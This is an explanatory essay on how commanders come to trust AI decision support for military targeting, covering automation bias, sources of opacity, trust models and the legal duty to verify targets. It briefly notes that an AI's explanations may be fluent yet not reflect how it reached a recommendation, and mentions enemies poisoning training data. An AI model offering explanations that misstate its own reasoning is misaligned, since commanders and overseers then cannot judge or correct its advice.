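# Trust in military AI decision support and how opacity affects commanders' risk assessments

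## Decision support, trust and opacity: the basic terms

A military decision support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and offers a commander or operator information, predictions or recommendations, which a human may accept or reject. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when they ran largely on decision trees that specialists built by hand. Newer systems increasingly use machine learning, in which engineers train a statistical model on large numbers of examples and the model's internal settings replace written rules. This lets the software handle more kinds of data, including drone video, intercepted speech and social media posts, but makes the path from data to output much harder to follow. A commander who acts on such an output may make a life-or-death decision based on a calculation that nobody in the headquarters can reconstruct.

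A decision support system (DSS) can describe a situation, forecast how it will develop, recommend an action, or do any mix of these (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). Armed forces want such software for maintenance, resupply and medical care as well as targeting. Much of the debate is about targeting, because an error there can kill the wrong people.

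### From sensor to decision

A brigade headquarters looking for enemy armour might collect drone video of a tree line, satellite data, and radio and mobile phone signals. A vision model compares shapes in the video with patterns learned from labelled images and gives each shape a category and a score. This output is only a description, such as "armoured fighting vehicle". Fusion software then links the shape to other data, perhaps a radio emission from the same grid square an hour earlier, and turns the description into a prediction that the shape is an enemy battle tank, with 85 per cent confidence. A ranking step places the tank among thirty other candidates according to preset weights for threat and value. A planning module then pairs it with a weapon and displays a proposal to strike it with long-range artillery. The example adapts one in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report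 that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

The commander can now approve, refuse, send the drone back for another look, or ask an intelligence officer for a second source. The screen does not show the choices people made earlier. They chose the training images, the score below which the software discards a shape, and the weights that rank the vehicles on the list. A human may never look at the vehicles ranked near the bottom. The figure of 85 per cent can be read as a frequency only if testers have compared scores with outcomes in similar conditions. In that case, about fifteen of every hundred vehicles with this score are something else. Without that comparison, the figure is a value on the model's own scale and does not show how often the software is wrong.

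Fielded systems cover different parts of this path. The Maven Smart System, which US forces use, combines sensor feeds and target lists on one screen. Israel's Lavender scores and ranks individual people, according to Wood and colleagues' summary of press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

### How a DSS differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon carries out the last step without a person. After someone activates it, it strikes when its sensor readings fit a generalised "target profile". The ICRC (2021) stresses that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

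An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in a decision support system (DSS) kills nobody unless a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun derive different safeguards from this difference. Designers and commanders can restrict a weapon's target types, area and duration before launch, and can give operators a way to intervene. The main safeguard for a DSS is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

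The boundary between decision support and autonomy depends on settings and orders as much as on the machine. The American Patriot air defence missile system detects and selects targets. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage them, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages them without the operator. A DSS also moves closer to autonomy when its users approve every nomination within seconds, even if its manual leaves the decision to them.

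Both therefore raise questions of trust, though at different moments. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand how it will behave in circumstances nobody has yet seen. The user of a DSS judges each output as it comes and can check it against other sources if there is time. Wood and colleagues think the worries about weapons with limited autonomy mostly concern reliability, predictability and mistakes in targeting. A DSS that recommends targets raises the further worry that people will offload the decision about whom to attack onto it.

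### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system in the expectation that it will perform as needed, when its failure would do harm. Trust requires this risk, and most definitions include a sense of vulnerability, as Balis and O'Neill (2022) observe in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Older accounts of trust between people also require a belief in the other party's goodwill, and some critics conclude that nobody can properly trust a machine, because it has no motives. Balis and O'Neill still use the term for machines, arguing that positive expectations of how the system will behave may be enough.

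Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, rather than what they say or feel about the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and note that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

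People can rely on a system they do not trust. A platoon leader may distrust a drone alarm that has sounded falsely four times in a week, yet still order her soldiers under cover whenever it sounds at night. She has no other sensor, and ignoring one true alarm would be worse than losing another hour of sleep. The reverse can happen too, as when an officer tells a researcher that he trusts the targeting software but has an analyst recheck every nomination. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to how people use a system, and a log of approvals does not establish that anyone was convinced.

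Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time over open desert but only 60 per cent among buildings, an officer who trusts it equally in both places has misjudged it in at least one. Such gaps are to be expected because AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of flooded buildings in Houston, which would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different.

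Well-calibrated trust can still lead an officer to approve wrong targets, because calibration concerns averages and each attack is a single case. If 90 of 100 nominations are right, an officer who believes the system is right 90% of the time and accepts all 100 has well-calibrated trust but approves ten wrong targets. Researchers have a stricter standard, *appropriate reliance*, which Raees and Papangelis describe as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Their search for experiments that measured it objectively produced 729 records, of which 22 qualified. Twenty of those 22 used novices, so there is little research on how experienced professionals perform by this standard.

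### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses something the software failed to flag. An operator makes an error of commission, for example, by approving a strike on a farm truck that the software has labelled a rocket launcher, even though the video plainly shows hay bales. An error of omission occurs when the software gives no warning about a clinic next to the target and nobody checks the map. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the bias as a tendency to rely on machine outputs even when other available information may call them into question, and states that pressure and stress make it worse.

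The condition about other information is important when a system is opaque. A user who accepts a wrong output, with no contrary sign in view and no way to check it, may have had bad luck or a bad system, so accepting the output does not by itself demonstrate bias.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when that advice is at least as good as the alternative. Its possible causes, according to Raees and Papangelis, include people's confidence in their ability to decide unaided and a belief that the machine's advice is inferior. Aversion can also lead to deaths, for instance if an officer dismisses a correct warning that civilians have entered a building.

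The absence of automation bias in a group does not imply algorithm aversion, or vice versa. Researchers have to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, because over-reliance shows when the advice is wrong and under-reliance when it is right. Suppose a decision support system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. An officer who rejects 20 of the right ones and accepts 10 of the wrong ones shows signs of both tendencies, because she under-relied on a quarter of the right recommendations and over-relied on half of the wrong ones. A colleague who accepts all 80 right ones and rejects all 20 wrong ones shows neither. The overall acceptance rate hides such differences. The first officer accepted 70 recommendations, the same number as someone who accepted 70 right ones and no wrong ones.

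### Four sources of opacity

Opacity means that users cannot tell how or why a system reached its output. The term covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Complexity is the most familiar source of opacity. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a simple formula and gives the same answer every time. A machine-learning model applies numerical settings learned in training, and Holland Michel's report for the ICRC notes that it may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs, for reasons that are unclear. Full access to the software would not solve this, because it may contain no rule that a person could read.

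Secrecy can make even a simple calculation opaque. A company may keep its method a trade secret, and an armed force may classify the data or the design. Probasco and colleagues reviewed a sample of mostly American products but lacked exact information about how each one worked. They expect military decision-makers to face a similar difficulty. Contracts and security clearances can remove this kind of opacity, at least for selected users.

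Some opacity comes from gaps in the user's knowledge. An operator may have the documentation and the clearance but still not know what a confidence score means or which conditions make it less reliable. For systems involved in lethal decisions, Probasco and colleagues suggest rigorous examinations and a formal qualification in addition to classroom study and practice.

Finally, people can lose track of how an output was produced as it passes between systems and staff. For example, an analyst marks a house as suspect because of one intercepted call. A second system imports the mark as a fact, a planner merges two lists, and a week later a commander sees a grid reference with a priority number. Nobody involved can explain more than their own step. The ICRC warns that where several systems feed a single process, a fault in one can cascade through all the planning that follows. If three steps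 are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 times in a hundred (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A commander who sees only the 90 per cent from the final step will overestimate the reliability of the result.

Explainable AI refers to methods that give users some account of an output, such as its source data, the features that influenced it or a stated confidence. These methods can help when opacity comes from a system's complexity or from lost records of where its information came from. They cannot show users a source they lack clearance to see, and they do little for users who cannot interpret the explanation.

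Researchers disagree about how much opacity should weaken trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) holds that people who use an opaque system may have little reason to trust it, because it remains at least partly unpredictable to them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) grants that opacity raises doubts about reliability, control and lawfulness, but argues that human judgement in deploying and using such systems can mitigate many of them. That seems most plausible when users soon learn whether an output was right, which they may never do after a strike on a distant building.

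### The commander's risk assessment

A commander's risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of harm to the mission, friendly forces and civilians. Staff officers prepare much of the material, but the officer with authority over the operation makes the assessment and is accountable for it. The commander begins it during planning and revises it before approving an attack and again as conditions change. Military risk doctrine formalises this process. The time available can range from weeks or months for planned targeting, by Holland Michel's account, to seconds for air defence.

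A DSS supplies some of the likelihoods in this estimate, such as how likely it is that civilians are inside a building. The chance that its outputs are wrong is a separate hazard, which the commander has to weigh before authorising the system. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a DSS, and to prepare those forces to adapt its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Opacity makes it harder to judge both the likelihoods and the chance of error. When a screen shows no civilians at an address, it may mean that sensors covered the building and found nobody, or that no sensor covered it. A commander who cannot trace the output does not know which is the case, even though the risk is very different in each.

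A commander can reasonably believe a recommendation to varying degrees even when nobody can inspect how it was derived. Test results might justify confidence that outputs of a certain type are usually right in certain conditions, but still leave open whether the current conditions are among them or whether this particular output is an exception.

Several kinds of evidence help answer this question. Theory and legal analysis can establish what a commander would be justified in believing or obliged to check, but not what commanders do. Doctrine records what armed forces instruct commanders to do, and testing measures how often a system fails under test conditions. Surveys record what officers say. Experiments show what participants do with advice when no lives are at stake. Accident investigations reconstruct real failures in detail, but they are few and begin only after something has gone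 wrong. Reports from recent wars come closest to actual use but are the hardest to verify.

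## How soldiers come to trust a machine, and whether they need to understand it

Psychologists who study trust in machines have long assumed that users will not fully understand them. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes decision support systems. They argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding impractical. A commander who cannot follow a system's calculation is therefore in a familiar position. The important questions are what else can support her trust and whether that is enough when people may die.

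### Three models of trust in automation

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use fits that intent. Opacity removes most of the process ground but can leave the other two. An officer can watch a vehicle classifier succeed and fail for months without knowing how it works. If she also knows which terrain its designers built it for, she has a reason to doubt it elsewhere. Secrecy can remove the purpose ground as well, for instance when a supplier will not disclose what it designed the system to find.

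Users may base their trust mostly on how well a machine performs. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* describes two experiments with a simulated process-control task, in which operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. In targeting, however, operators often can't see results as quickly as they can in a simulated plant.

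Hoff and Bashir (2015) start from the user and distinguish three kinds of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality, for example. Situational trust depends on circumstances, including workload, perceived risk and the user's confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from what the user has heard about the system beforehand and from experience of using it. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak (2017) considers this model the most detailed account of how the field in which people use a machine may affect their trust in it.

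Opacity removes the part of learned trust that comes from knowing how the system works, leaving the parts that come from reputation and experience. It does not affect the user's disposition or circumstances, which have more influence when the user has little experience with the system. Two majors who receive the same opaque software on the same day may trust it to very different degrees because one likes gadgets and the other is short of sleep.

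In *"Trust but Verify"* (2018), a paper on autonomous weapons, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on values. A soldier trusts her rifle because it has fired whenever she pulled the trigger. She trusts a comrade because she knows what he cares about, so she expects him to act well even in a situation new to them both. Opacity weakens predictability, but testing and use can restore much of it. Opacity does more damage to trust based on values, because nobody can inspect a machine-learning model to find what it would prioritize in an unforeseen case, assuming it has anything worth calling values.

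*AI, Trust, and Teaming* is more hopeful. It draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people asking whether they can trust someone may mean whether that person is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. The paper argues that an opaque targeting system can count as capable and reliable if it repeatedly passes tests, and even as ethical if it always holds back when a target is unclear or civilian casualties would be high. Only sincerity seems out of reach. But restraint that testers have observed in trials is another regularity in the system's behavior, and it gives little guidance about cases unlike the trials, where trust in the system's values would matter.

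### Trust inside a chain of command

These models mostly describe one user and one machine. A staff officer rarely picks her own software, and may have orders to use it. If she does, her use of it shows obedience, and the trust that matters is her trust in the people who tested it, bought it and told her to use it. Those people know different things. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that a senior commander may decide to field a system based on a general understanding of what it can do, while the unit can consider which of its members know it best.

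Balis and O'Neill describe a "transitive trust" that passes from a person to a machine. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence. The army helped to restore it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. Nobody had to explain the machine to the paratroopers, who were convinced because a bad pack would have killed the supervisor. Someone who vouches for targeting software takes no such risk, and its mistakes may harm civilians who had no say in its use. Transitive trust also weakens as a technology spreads. When Balis and O'Neill wrote in 2022, the AI decision-support tools in UK defence were fairly simple and had few users, who had helped to develop them or knew the developers.

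Balis and O'Neill divide trust in military AI into five "trust points": the purpose for which a force deploys it, the data that go in, the processing, the outputs, and the organisation around it. They treat overall trust as the product of trust at each point, so zero at any one means zero overall. Taken literally, this also means that moderate doubts compound, since 0.8 at each point gives only about 0.33. They propose no scale, so the arithmetic is only illustrative, but it helps to locate the effect of opacity, which lowers trust in the processing. A force can compensate with better data, checked outputs or a better-prepared headquarters, as long as some trust in the processing remains.

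Experience could fill the gap, but armed forces gain it slowly. Balis and O'Neill contrast them with financial firms, where trading constantly validates an algorithm's decisions. Armed forces seldom fight, and may see the effect of a decision only after a long delay and mixed up with other causes. Exercises help but only approximate combat. An officer who wants to see a hundred outcomes before she trusts a system may finish her tour first. The cost of failure also makes trust harder to earn, because people hold technology to a higher standard than humans when lives are at stake.

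### The case for explanations, and Wood's reply

When soldiers have little experience with a system, an explanation of its recommendations seems the obvious substitute. A success rate does not show which recommendations are wrong. If the software showed why it had identified a truck as a rocket launcher, a commander might catch the mistake before anyone fired, and investigators could later reconstruct the decision. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI, partly for legal reasons.

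The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly help engineers. Engineers who are training a model or diagnosing a failure have the time and skill to interpret them. An operator mostly needs to know when the system will work and when it will not, which she can know without knowing why.

Explanations can also mislead the user. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heatmaps show which parts of a photograph of a dog counted towards a classification. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks very similar to the one for "transverse flute". An explanation detailed enough to expose such a fault may take too long to read in combat and may require a computer scientist's training to understand.

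Wood also worries about the effect on organisations. Commanders may assume that anyone can run a system that explains itself, or that training on one such system carries over to another, and so cut the long training that teaches operators a system's quirks. Explainability would then become a "check box" that clears a system for use even though nobody in the unit can predict its behaviour.

To show what explanation leaves out, Wood describes his dog Buddy, who has at least six ways of sniffing. One means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before Wood can stop him, so Wood puts him on the lead at once. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniff is a bit faster and more frantic than usual, but the stranger could do little with that information without knowing how Buddy usually sniffs.

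Part of this argument applies only to autonomous weapons. Wood observes that nobody can read an explanation while a weapon operates without supervision, but a DSS has a user who could read one. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems cautiously, accepting missed targets to avoid false ones. An officer who receives a list produced under looser settings has good reason to ask about those settings, and familiarity with the outputs may not reveal them.

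"Explanation" can also mean very different things. *Practical Judgment* gives a hypothetical example in which security software flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator reviews the video, sees no weapon and drops the matter. She needs the footage but not an account of the model's reasoning. Wood's objections are much stronger against heatmaps and lists of weighted factors than against a link to the source, which an operator can check without knowing anything about machine learning. It takes experiments to find out whether either type of explanation improves decisions.

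### Humans as handlers

Wood develops his alternative in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, where he argues that soldiers should treat an opaque system roughly as a handler treats a combat assault dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but has worked with it long enough to know when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for the decision to let it off the lead.

The paper follows a system from design to repair. Designers can build in information that handlers can use, including processes they can audit. Future handlers then join the system's training, where they learn what data it trains on, watch it make mistakes, see how engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. During deployment, an officer may order a handler to use the system, but the handler judges whether conditions allow it and must halt a strike that would put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards, handlers help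 technicians find faults and have some say over retraining.

This requires far more of an armed force than a few days' training on a user interface. It also restores a modest role for explanations. The paper acknowledges that they might help a handler who already knows the system to predict it better, but says they might also give her a false sense of security and dull her instincts. It adds that only research on actual teams can show which effect is stronger.

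### Judgement as a limited resource

*Practical Judgment*, which Wood wrote with Andrew Rebera, focuses on the commander rather than the system. Its default position is that she should not use an opaque system. She should then ask whether she can make the decisions ahead of her without it. The paper treats judgement as a limited resource. Fatigue, stress and overload deplete it, rest restores it, and it runs out more slowly for a veteran than for a novice. In the main example, a commander can cope with the forces an enemy is massing against her, but foresees that another front or sabotage in her rear areas would overwhelm her.

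If a commander expects to run out of judgement before the critical decisions are over, she should first turn to her subordinates or to deterministic software, which follows fixed rules. If that is not enough, she can hand selected tasks to an opaque system, such as analysing surveillance data or launching interceptors under preset conditions. She should limit where and when the system operates, and the less she knows about it, the more cautious those limits should be. If she understands it too poorly to set those limits, she should not use it. Her superiors should withhold the system from officers whose judgement they doubt.

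The sequence is sensible and guards against using AI out of habit, but it depends on self-assessment. Tired people can misjudge how tired they are, and the commander would call on the opaque system when she is least able to notice its mistakes. The paper also holds that someone who has delegated only what was necessary should end the day close to 0 on an imagined scale of remaining judgement that starts at 100. This rule is meant to prevent needless delegation and the resulting loss of skill, but it leaves almost no judgement in reserve for a surprise attack at dusk.

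### Does experience transfer?

Both proposals work only if past experience of a system remains a guide to what it will do next. This is doubtful in new terrain, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* warns. A good handler would know this and be careful, but she would not know how the system would fail, and it might give no sign of failing. A dog in strange surroundings may hesitate or pull at the lead, whereas a classifier can give a high score to a shape unlike anything in its training data. Balis and O'Neill cite a press report about a US Air Force targeting AI that estimated its own success rate at 90 per cent when the true figure was about 25 per cent. They also mention software that monitors its own inputs and alerts the operator when these begin to shift, which would give a handler a warning similar to the dog's.

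An enemy who also studies the system can make an operator's experience with it unreliable. Suppose an operator has learned over a year that a detector mistakes a certain inflatable decoy for a tank, and she now dismisses those detections. If the enemy notices, he can disguise real tanks as that decoy, and she will dismiss them too. He can also cause errors through electronic warfare or by poisoning the system's training data.

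Updates may be the hardest case, since they can make an operator's experience obsolete overnight without any change on the battlefield. *Practical Judgment* notes that engineers may retrain a model within weeks or months. That may not leave time for a full review before the next version replaces it. An operator who knew that the old version confused water tankers with fuel tankers at dusk cannot assume that the new one does, or that this is still its worst fault. Handlers who take part in the retraining would have a head start, but a platform with thousands of users cannot involve them all. Balis and O'Neill suggest "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the continuing airworthiness of aircraft. Trust would then depend less on the user's familiarity with the system and more on fresh testing after each change.

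The comparison with animals establishes that people can responsibly rely on a partner whose mind they cannot inspect, but it is a weaker guide to how well familiarity helps them predict that partner's behaviour. In 2024 Wood thought that an animal psychologist would probably predict a particular dog's actions far less well than its handler. In a note, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* concedes that trust based on familiarity may not come with accurate prediction, that pet owners are not always the better predictors, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. This is a problem for a commander, because her trust in a system can grow without her getting any better at predicting what it will do.

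The same paper also points out that a frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, whereas a fault in a networked AI can appear on many platforms at once, and that handlers may grow too fond of their machines. One soldier in a bomb disposal unit ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, although one reason for having such robots is to spare soldiers that danger. The paper argues that soldiers should be close enough to a system to know it without becoming too attached to lose it, and that armed forces will probably never find a permanent solution.

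Human subordinates are opaque as well, but a commander can question them. She can ask a lieutenant why he thinks a house is empty, and press him if the answer is weak. His account may be incomplete or self-serving, but it often helps her separate what he saw from what he assumed. He may also notice something nobody told him to look for, such as a wedding party, and he can face a court martial if he acts recklessly. Software cannot be punished, and the closest a commander can come to questioning it is to ask for an explanation. A language model can produce fluent answers to her questions, but they may not reflect how it reached the recommendation.

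### When there is no right answer to check

Most of these examples involve classifications that somebody could in principle check, such as whether a vehicle was a tank. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, argues that reliability is a poor standard once AI begins to predict an enemy's intentions or draft plans. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on spurious correlations. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles, such as the location of the enemy's artillery, have a right answer that more data can help to find, while mysteries, such as what the enemy commander will do if his flank gives way, have no right answer.

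Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people watch a system less closely when it seldom fails.

Pfaff proposes that commanders instead assess "cognitive fit", meaning how well people, software, data and procedures work together in a particular environment. Representational fit concerns whether the system detects what is relevant and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without overloading anyone. Inferential fit concerns whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations of events that suit the context and can guide action. Adaptive fit concerns whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback then changes how the staff understands the situation. Staffs would reassess all three in every decision cycle. Suppose a system predicts that the enemy will withdraw on Tuesday,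 but fresh enemy troops arrive. A staff concerned only with reliability would record an error, while one assessing cognitive fit would also ask whether it has misread the enemy's aims and whether its own objective still makes sense.

Assessing cognitive fit suits planning better than a success rate does, and regular reassessment gives the staff a chance to notice when an update has changed the system's behaviour. But it is less precise, because Pfaff sets no threshold at which fit becomes too poor for a mission. The staff who assess fit are also partly assessing themselves. Pfaff compares commanders to predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive. That may describe a campaign, but it is a bad model for a single strike, because a strike on the wrong house kills the people inside. Cognitive fit also still requires understanding, since the staff need a plausible explanation of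 what the enemy is doing even if nobody can explain the model.

### Plans too creative to follow

An AI's best plans may fail that test. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that the more creative an AI's plan is, the less commanders will understand it at first. Their evidence comes largely from games. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Systems that learn by playing against themselves learn whatever wins, whether or not people can understand it. Such a system might offer an explanation afterwards, but Hill and Blair compare this to the story of Santa Claus, which explains the presents well enough to satisfy a child but is untrue. A commander must then either act on a plan she neither understands nor trusts, or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who accepts such plans.

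One proposal would replace explanation with cross-checks modelled on artillery, where a mission proceeds only if independently calculated firing data match. Several separately developed AIs would analyse the same problem. The commander could justifiably place some trust in a recommendation the AIs agreed on, and people would investigate any disagreement.

The value of agreement between systems depends on whether they fail independently. If three systems each err one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three err together only once in a thousand cases. If they all draw on the same faulty intelligence, they could err together as often as once in ten. Plans are harder to check than firing data. Firing data are a puzzle in Pfaff's sense, and an observer can see where the shell lands, but when two planning systems disagree, the staff can only compare them with each other. Other systems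 are also unlikely to propose a truly original plan, so requiring agreement would tend to filter out the creative plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to use. Having the other systems evaluate the plan instead of drawing up their own might avoid this.

Games may also make the dilemma look more common than it will be. In Go the rules never change, a program can play millions of practice games, and the final score shows whether its strategy worked. A war simulation relies on its designers' guesses about the enemy, and a plan may score well only because it exploits a wrong guess. A commander who cannot follow the machine's reasoning cannot tell such a plan from one that would work in a real war.

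Hill and Blair draw a parallel with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War, when Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Sherman, however, knew and trusted Grant, could raise objections with him directly, and could see that Grant shared the danger.

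## Why unclear calculations weaken confidence in legal compliance

The law of armed conflict requires a commander who approves an attack to check what it will hit, so she cannot rely on trust alone. If she cannot trace an AI recommendation back to its evidence, she may not know whether she has checked enough, even when the recommendation is right.

### What the law asks of a commander

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using a house or school this way, the commander must presume that it is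 civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm she expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates.

Article 57 adds duties of precaution, which Queguiner lists in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Forces must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) writes that the duty to verify is probably also part of customary law. He notes that "feasible" usually means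 practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, not on what investigators learn later. Australia and the United Kingdom both recorded this understanding when they ratified the Protocol. A strike that kills a family may therefore be lawful if a reasonable commander with the same information would have believed their house was a headquarters. A commander who strikes a real headquarters on a hunch may still have breached her duty to verify the target.

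This standard does not let a commander accept the information she is given without question. Wolf quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct her forces to use available technical means to identify targets. If a DSS lets her open its source records with one click, that information is available to her. If she chose a system that discards those records, she helped make the information unavailable, and it is unclear how far a court would excuse her for lacking it.

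### A recommendation to strike a building

Suppose a DSS recommends a strike on a building at the edge of a town. It labels the building a battalion command post, with a score of 0.91, and estimates that two civilians are inside. All of this may be correct, but the commander cannot tell what the label, score and estimate are based on.

The label, with a score of 0.91, could come from military radio traffic transmitted from the roof, which is evidence of what the building contributes to the enemy's operations. The same label and score could also come from the phone habits of the people inside resembling those of known officers, a pattern that could fit a delivery firm equally well.

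The age of the evidence matters because the building's legal status depends on its present use. If the radio traffic stopped eleven days ago, the headquarters may have moved out and displaced families may have moved in. A commander who saw the date would notice this risk, but one who saw only the score would not, unless the software gives old data less weight.

She also needs to know whether two reports are independent. Suppose one in ten such buildings houses a headquarters, and a report of military activity is six times as likely at a headquarters as elsewhere. One report raises the probability from 10 to 40 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to 80 per cent. If both reports come from the same informant, who spoke to two agencies, the probability remains at 40 per cent, but software that counts them as two sources will show 80 per cent.

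An estimate of two civilians in a building could come from watching the door for two days or from dividing the district's population by its number of buildings. If it is an average across forty buildings, all eighty people could be sheltering in one basement. A commander who is not told which method was used would have to judge proportionality by weighing the military advantage against a number whose meaning she does not know.

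Her staff could settle all these points from source records, without an explanation of the model's internal settings. So even if Wood is right that operators seldom need such an explanation, most of the legal problem remains. Without the records, she cannot tell whether another drone flight would add new information, so she cannot tell whether the duty to do everything feasible requires one.

### Verification begins before the operator sees a name

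Wolf points out that legal debate about these systems has centred on the human operator, especially how long she has to decide, what she knows and how biased she may be. He instead examines choices that other people make earlier. His example is the reported use of Lavender, the Israeli system that scores individuals, though he does not assume the reports are accurate.

In Wolf's account, people first decide which class of persons or objects the force may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group. They then choose how to sort individuals into that class and which features to use. The software and an operator do the sorting, and the force then has to identify and locate each person. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage. Otherwise, careless identification could undo careful legal work. In 1999, for example, NATO struck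 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building.

The choice of features is especially important. Some features are the facts that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, while others are proxies that only correlate with those facts. A uniform is usually a good proxy, but fighters who hide among civilians don't wear one. A system may therefore combine many weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone or address, neither of which makes anyone a lawful target. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten proxies has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing. An officer who sees only a name and a recommendation does not know which of these cases applies.

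Someone must also decide how closely a person must match the profile to be listed. Wolf supposes that 99 per cent of the people who match a profile completely are real targets, but that only half of all real targets match it completely. If the force accepts people who show 90 per cent of the features, it will miss fewer fighters but list more civilians. This threshold applies to everybody on the list, and an officer may have chosen it months before the strike. It affects civilians at least as much as any later approval of a strike, but the commander who gives that approval may not know who chose the threshold or why.

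Wolf thinks a precaution is feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower calculation would halve the number of wrong nominations. If 200 in every 1,000 are wrong, it removes 100, which could justify considerable delay. If only 10 are wrong, it removes five, and the same delay may not be justified. This reading gives armed forces more discretion than the words "everything feasible" suggest, and a stricter lawyer might reject it. Either way, a force that has never measured its error rate cannot work out which further checks the law requires. Wolf therefore makes measuring that rate the first precaution in choosing the features.

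Wolf's article uses the phrase "rate of false positives" for two different quantities. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 2,000 of them fighters, software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the civilians and found half of the fighters would list 980 civilians and 1,000 fighters. Those 980 people are 1 per cent of the town's civilians but almost 50 per cent of the list. A legal adviser who is told that the error rate is 1 per cent therefore needs to ask what it is a percentage of.

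The operator can still catch mistakes by judging whether a nomination looks plausible or by checking something the software has not used. Wolf doubts that the operator could retrace the whole calculation in the time available. He expects the value of a plausibility check to depend on the operator's time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the system is. According to the press reports about Lavender, operators checked only that the nominated person was male. That check can catch a woman listed by mistake but not a misidentified man. A useful check has to target the mistakes a system actually makes, and people can usually find an opaque system's mistakes only by testing it.

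### Weapons reviews and software updates

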